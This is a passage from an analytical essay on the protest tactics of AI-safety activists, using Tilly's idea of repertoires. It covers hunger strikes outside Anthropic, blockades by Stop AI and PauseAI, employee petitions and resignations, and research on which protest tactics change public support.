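- Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
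- His health falls below limits that he has set for himself.

Anthropic controls only the first two conditions for ending the fast, and governments control the next two. The last four would end it without anyone conceding anything. A traditional hunger striker gains leverage from seeming unable to back down, and Callender gave up some of that leverage by announcing when he would stop. But doing so made the fast safer and meant he could claim a small success, since a warning label is a much smaller concession than a halt. If Anthropic added the label, he planned to take the same demand to OpenAI.

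### What a fast can do to a company

Prisoners on hunger strike put pressure on the state because it has custody of them and will take the blame if they die. A company isn't responsible in this way for a person on the pavement outside. It loses no sales or working hours, and it can wait. Few people walk past an office on Howard Street. On this view, a hunger strike against an AI company lacks the conditions that once made the tactic effective.

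Callender thinks the pressure comes through reputation. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes him as saying that having to fast for more than 40 days would be "bad press for Anthropic". Reichstadter appealed instead to employees, who walked past him on their way to work. He retold to Sheremet the Bible story in which God agrees to spare Sodom for the sake of ten righteous people, and said he wanted to see whether Anthropic had ten people of integrity.

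The press coverage gives Callender's answer some support. When about 20 Stop AI members held a press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that came in response to the press release. At least three technology sites had covered Callender by his fifth day, though his timing was good because Anthropic's share sale the week before had already put the company in the news. Coverage also doesn't necessarily lead to a concession. Reichstadter got plenty of coverage in 2025, and Amodei still did not reply.

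### Fast diffusion and slow change

The fasts in San Francisco and London were only a few days apart, which does not fit easily with Tilly's view that repertoires change slowly. *How Repertoires Evolve* (2013), by the Oxford sociologist Michael Biggs, examines suicide protest, a far more extreme tactic in which people kill themselves for a collective cause without harming anyone else. The modern form dates from June 1963, when the Buddhist monk Thich Quang Duc burned himself to death in Saigon over the South Vietnamese government's treatment of Buddhists. Photographs of his death went around the world, so people could adopt the tactic without having met anyone from Vietnam. By the end of the decade, people in the United States and Czechoslovakia had died in the same way for other causes. Biggs had earlier gathered more than 500 cases from the four decades after 1963.

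The spread of suicide protest is hard to reconcile with Tilly's account, in which tactics change by small steps from one campaign to the next. The form arrived nearly complete and crossed continents within a few years, though most of its later users had never seen it before. Tracing carriers is also less useful here, because a tactic can spread through a photograph between groups that share no members. Tilly's account better explains which forms become routine. Suicide protest stayed very rare in most countries, and the cases Biggs found were concentrated in a few, including India, Vietnam and South Korea.

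The AI hunger strikes are a weaker challenge to Tilly. Suffragettes and Irish republicans had made the hunger strike familiar in Britain a century earlier, and American activists knew it just as well. Trazzi chose a tactic from an existing repertoire, which people can do in a week even if the repertoire takes decades to change. A hunger strike also differs from suicide protest in that the person fasting can stop. Trazzi and Reichstadter both stopped when their health failed, and Callender's conditions allowed for that possibility.

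### Where the groups stop

Pho described a gap between the urgency that AI safety advocates express and their openness to drastic measures. PauseAI's rules forbid breaking the law and Stop AI's forbid violence, although one might think that people who expect human extinction would do almost anything to prevent it.

Stop AI had to enforce its rule of nonviolence in November 2025. The group said that Kirchner, a senior member, had renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member, and that it feared he might attack OpenAI staff. Callers told the police that he had threatened to kill people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told employees to shelter in place. Stop AI denounced his alleged actions and said it had warned the authorities and AI companies. PauseAI's American organisation said it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded. When Kaufmyn's trial began in 2026, nobody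 in Stop AI had seen Kirchner since he disappeared.

Tilly thought that a record of a group's deliberations could reveal whether habit was limiting its choices. The reports of this dispute are a partial record of that kind, and they suggest that members followed a deliberate rule against violence. They knew violence was possible and refused when one of their founders reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. To show a strong repertoire in Tilly's sense, the reports would also need some sign that members passed over acceptable tactics because they were unfamiliar, and there is no such sign.

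In April 2026 someone attacked Altman's home in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. He had posted on PauseAI's public chat server, where the group said it found no explicit calls to violence. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting there after being told it would. Posting on a group's open forum is poor evidence that the group had any part in what the poster later did, and nothing in these accounts shows that either group was involved in the attack.

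Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of the protest groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating groups that want regulation or a pause with those that seek to destroy technology by force. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because organising would "give people something other than violence to do".

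## Explaining the choice of tactics: employees, targets and results

Guido Reichstadter brought blockades and hunger strikes to AI safety from earlier causes, as Tilly's idea of learned habit would predict. But people may also repeat a tactic because they have no other option, because it suits the kind of opponent they face, or because they think it will work. These explanations often predict the same behaviour, so they are easiest to tell apart when something changes, such as the opponent or the odds of success, and protesters either adapt or carry on as before.

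| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned habit | People use forms they know and keep them when circumstances change | A group quickly drops a familiar form that has failed |
| Position | Insiders and outsiders with the same fear act differently | Employees and outsiders use the same forms |
| Target | The form changes when the opponent changes | A group treats a company and a government alike |
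| Calculation | Groups move towards whatever gets results | A group persists with a form that it thinks is ineffective |

### From Project Maven to Project Nimbus

Employees can refuse work, leak documents or resign, which protesters outside the company cannot do. In March 2018, news reports revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under a contract called Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and several resigned, as Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) recount in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it then published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, notes that AI researchers and engineers have bargaining power because companies cannot find enough of them.

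In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Hundreds of workers have since signed letters or joined demonstrations against it. In 2024 some Google employees held sit-ins at the company's offices, and Google fired about 50 people. The contract bars both companies from withdrawing their services in response to boycott pressure, and Pi and colleagues think this made the employees' protests ineffective.

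The employees were in much the same position in both disputes and began with the same tactic, but only the Maven petition worked. Some Nimbus protesters escalated to sit-ins, as people would if they chose tactics by their likely results. Others kept signing letters, which looks more like habit, although a letter can also help organisers find sympathetic colleagues.

### What the event data show

For *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) searched American newspapers for protest and other political action by Google and Microsoft workers up to March 2025. Two readers narrowed 11,859 articles to 154, which described 153 actions. Nearly a third of the actions concerned pay, benefits or employment status, and only seven concerned AI ethics.

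Abdalla also asked current and recent employees who had taken part in such actions to compare 37 tactics. They saw four at a time and picked the most and least risky, and the most and least effective. Each tactic's score is the share of times people picked it as "most" minus the share of times they picked it as "least", so scores run from −1 to 1.

| Tactic | Times used | Risk | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
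| Anonymous leak | 33 | −0.36 | 0.25 |
| Internal petition or forum discussion | 33 | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Lawsuit | 25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Public protest | 12 | −0.65 | −0.60 |
| Disruptive protest at work | 8 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Resignation as a public protest | 7 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Strike | 1 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

The raters thought a strike was safer than a lawsuit and much more effective, yet the record has 25 lawsuits and one strike. This looks like a strong repertoire in Tilly's sense, but it could also be because strikes are harder to organize. One person can file a lawsuit, while a strike needs many people who trust each other, and the raters may have been imagining a strike that was already organized. Only five people rated the full set. Newspapers also hear about every leak to their own reporters but may miss quieter forms of resistance.

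### Employees who fear a catastrophe

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names. The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to create an anonymous way of raising concerns with boards and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They wanted to protect employees who might later call for a slowdown, but did not call for one themselves.

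Others have left, including Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team. He resigned in early 2026 with an open letter, quoted in UnHerd, warning colleagues that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, of which AI was only one.

Outsiders have tried to prompt more resignations. In March 2026, about three dozen people protested at OpenAI's headquarters after the company replaced Anthropic as the Pentagon's main AI supplier. They chanted "Quit your job!" and chalked it on the street, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. In a leaked memo, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms mainly because it "cared about placating employees". He later apologised for the memo's tone. The memo is poor evidence of OpenAI's motives because Amodei works for a rival, but it suggests he thought employees could influence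 a contract.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

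Neither side describes the conduct that led to the firings as a protest. An event catalogue should therefore leave it out, though the letter could go on a separate list. Whichever account is right, employees thinking of contacting an outside evaluator now have more reason to worry about their jobs.

### Why employees have not gone on strike

No strike over the dangers of advanced AI appears in Abdalla's data or among the 43 disputes that Pi and colleagues studied. If one has happened elsewhere, it attracted little notice. People have gone on strike over AI's effect on their own work, including the Hollywood writers who won contractual protections in 2023.

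The writers had a union, but unions are rare in the American technology industry. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) describes why, drawing on interviews with 44 people who organise the industry's workers. Organisers usually have to win a majority vote at each company separately, employers retaliate, and many engineers hold visas tied to their jobs. American law also protects strikes over pay and conditions more clearly than strikes over what a company chooses to build.

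Employees also have strategic reasons to resign rather than strike. Those most likely to strike over safety are probably those who work on it. If no one else joined them, the company could keep developing its models with less safety research. An engineer with scarce skills can resign and find another job without coordinating with colleagues.

Unfamiliarity with the tactic is a weaker explanation for the absence of safety strikes. In November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The organisers placed themselves in a movement of "teachers, fast food workers, and others", according to the magazine Logic. They had learned from other workers, as Tilly would expect, and Google's staff have known how to stop work together ever since.

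### Companies and governments as targets

In *Confronting the State, the Corporation, and the Academy* (2008), Edward Walker, Andrew Martin and John McCarthy tested how the target of a protest affects its tactics. They used *New York Times* reports of American protests from 1960 to 1990 to compare tactics against governments, companies and educational institutions. They argued that protesters adapt to each opponent's weak points and to how it can respond. A government has police and routine channels for complaints, for example, while a company depends on its reputation and sales. They found that protesters were more confrontational towards companies and educational institutions than towards governments.

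Some AI protest fits this pattern. Stop AI's best-known blockades were at OpenAI's doors, while PauseAI's British branch marched to Downing Street to ask for a treaty. The protesters at OpenAI in March belonged to QuitGPT, a campaign that urged people to stop using ChatGPT. A boycott puts pressure on a company through its customers, and it is harder to use against a government because people cannot easily stop using government services.

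The choice of target explains marches and hunger strikes less well. PauseAI has marched against both kinds of target, and Reichstadter fasted against a mayor, then Anthropic, then City Hall, which is what we would expect if he chose the tactic out of habit.

Michaël Trazzi chose his hunger strike at Google DeepMind from tactics he had heard about, but he was also thinking about results. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* he said that Gandhi's fasts had inspired him, and that a short PauseAI protest he attended was no way to pressure a company. He thought putting pressure on a company required "coming every day" and "actually being annoying".

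### What gets results

Pi and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on outcomes. They collected 87 disputes over AI from an incident database, two earlier academic studies and the news, then kept the 43 in which identifiable people made concrete demands of an identifiable opponent. The challengers included people harmed by an AI system, public-interest groups, employees and sometimes regulators. The companies and public bodies they challenged denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted who could challenge them, defended the system, kept information secret, or made small concessions and delayed.

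Some challengers won quickly. In August 2020, British students forced the government to abandon an algorithm that had downgraded nearly 40% of A-level grades. The harm was immediate, it was clear who was responsible, and schools already had teachers' assessments to use instead. Other disputes ended in compensation or new laws, and many brought little change or remained unresolved.

Two of the 43, the 2023 pause letter and Reichstadter's 2025 fast at Anthropic, were AI safety protests. Pi and colleagues classify the response to each protest and its outcome as symbolic or non-existent. The letter prompted debate about regulation, but no laboratory paused. The harm the protesters feared had not yet happened, and their demands threatened the companies' main business.

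Pi and colleagues did not choose their 43 cases at random. They stopped adding cases once new ones revealed no new patterns, and they relied on public sources, which over-represent famous disputes. Those sources included earlier research on systems that institutions had abandoned, which probably increased the number of successes. The study is therefore more useful for suggesting why challenges succeed than for estimating how often they do.

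For cases like the pause letter, Pi and colleagues suggest first gathering evidence and winning procedural safeguards. PauseAI's 2025 letter about Google DeepMind's broken testing commitments was a step in that direction. But modest demands can fail too. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites California's SB 1047, a fairly light-touch bill on the largest AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

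Reichstadter decided to fast again in 2026, after Anthropic had ignored him the year before. If he was seeking a concession, this is evidence against the idea that he chose the tactic by calculating its likely results. It is weaker evidence if he wanted publicity or hoped to move employees' consciences.

### Testing messages and tactics

In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, reported a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about harms that AI might cause, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. On an index ranking the harms against each other, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

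*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test with 1,063 respondents, also found that messages about existential risk performed worst. Transformer reported another Social Change Lab finding, that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The issues that alarm people may therefore differ from those that move them to act.

In its funding proposal on Manifund, a grant-making site, Social Change Lab promised evidence that campaigners could use immediately. The results can help campaigners choose what to put on a placard, but the trial did not compare tactics such as marches and hunger strikes. No published experiment seems to have compared AI protest tactics, for example by showing some people a march at an AI company and others a blockade, then measuring their support for a pause.

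The closest evidence comes mainly from climate protest and concerns the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more radical groups change support for its moderate ones. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one on animal rights and one on climate change. People supported a moderate group more when they also read about a group that used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical demands did not have the same effect.

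A field study found a similar pattern. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%. The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to be sure that the disruption caused this small rise.

Radical tactics can still hurt the movements that use them. Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found in several experiments that extreme protest reduced support for the movement behind it, because observers thought the protest was immoral and identified less with the protesters.

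If these findings carry over to AI, Stop AI's blockades could reduce support for the group while making PauseAI look reasonable. PauseAI would benefit only if people could tell the two groups apart, which gives it a good reason to emphasise its split from Stop AI, but most of the public has probably heard of neither. The cause may also be too obscure for disruption to help. In *An expert survey on social movements and protest*, 69% of the experts thought disruptive tactics could be effective for issues with high public awareness and support, such as climate change. Many people want AI regulated, but far fewer have thought about pausing its development.

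### The dispute over a mass movement

AI safety advocates have mostly worked inside companies, governments and think tanks. Their gains have been fragile. For example, the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which included reporting requirements for developers.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for a much broader base, because customers, workers, investors and voters have more leverage over companies than safety researchers do. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, says that AI safety can't match the industry's money unless it allies with people worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. Those people mostly organise separately. A member of Social Change Lab, writing for Waging Nonviolence (2025), described resistance to AI as "disparate and localized" and contrasted it with the climate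 movement, which turned scattered worries into a shared demand.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the policy writer Anton Leicht argues against a mass movement because useful safety policies change as the technology does, while movements find it hard to change their demands. A campaign for a pause at GPT-4's level, for example, would already have been obsolete. People also can't see the risk of extinction fall as they can with road deaths, so a movement has no shared way to tell whether a new policy is working. The movement could easily drift towards more popular causes.

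Leicht also fears that a movement would damage the support AI safety already has. In 2025, 99 senators voted to reject a proposed ban on state AI laws, partly because the opposition looked genuine. If funders had organised that opposition, politicians could have dismissed it. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only when the public sees them as clearly separate, which is unlikely if they share funders. He would prefer groups that each speak for a particular part of the public, such as young people or artists.

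The London marches of 2026 partly support Leicht's worry about drift, since present harms such as data centres' water use competed with extinction for attention. But Leicht's point about obsolete demands applies less to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, which does not depend on any existing model. Some evidence also suggests that different fears need not compete. In experiments with about 10,800 American and British participants, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms.

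Both sides of this dispute reason from earlier movements. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, looks to the abolition of the slave trade, and other advocates look to climate activism. Leicht points to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind a single demand but could not easily move them on to another issue. All of them are trying to estimate which tactics will work, but they base their estimates on a few campaigns they already know.
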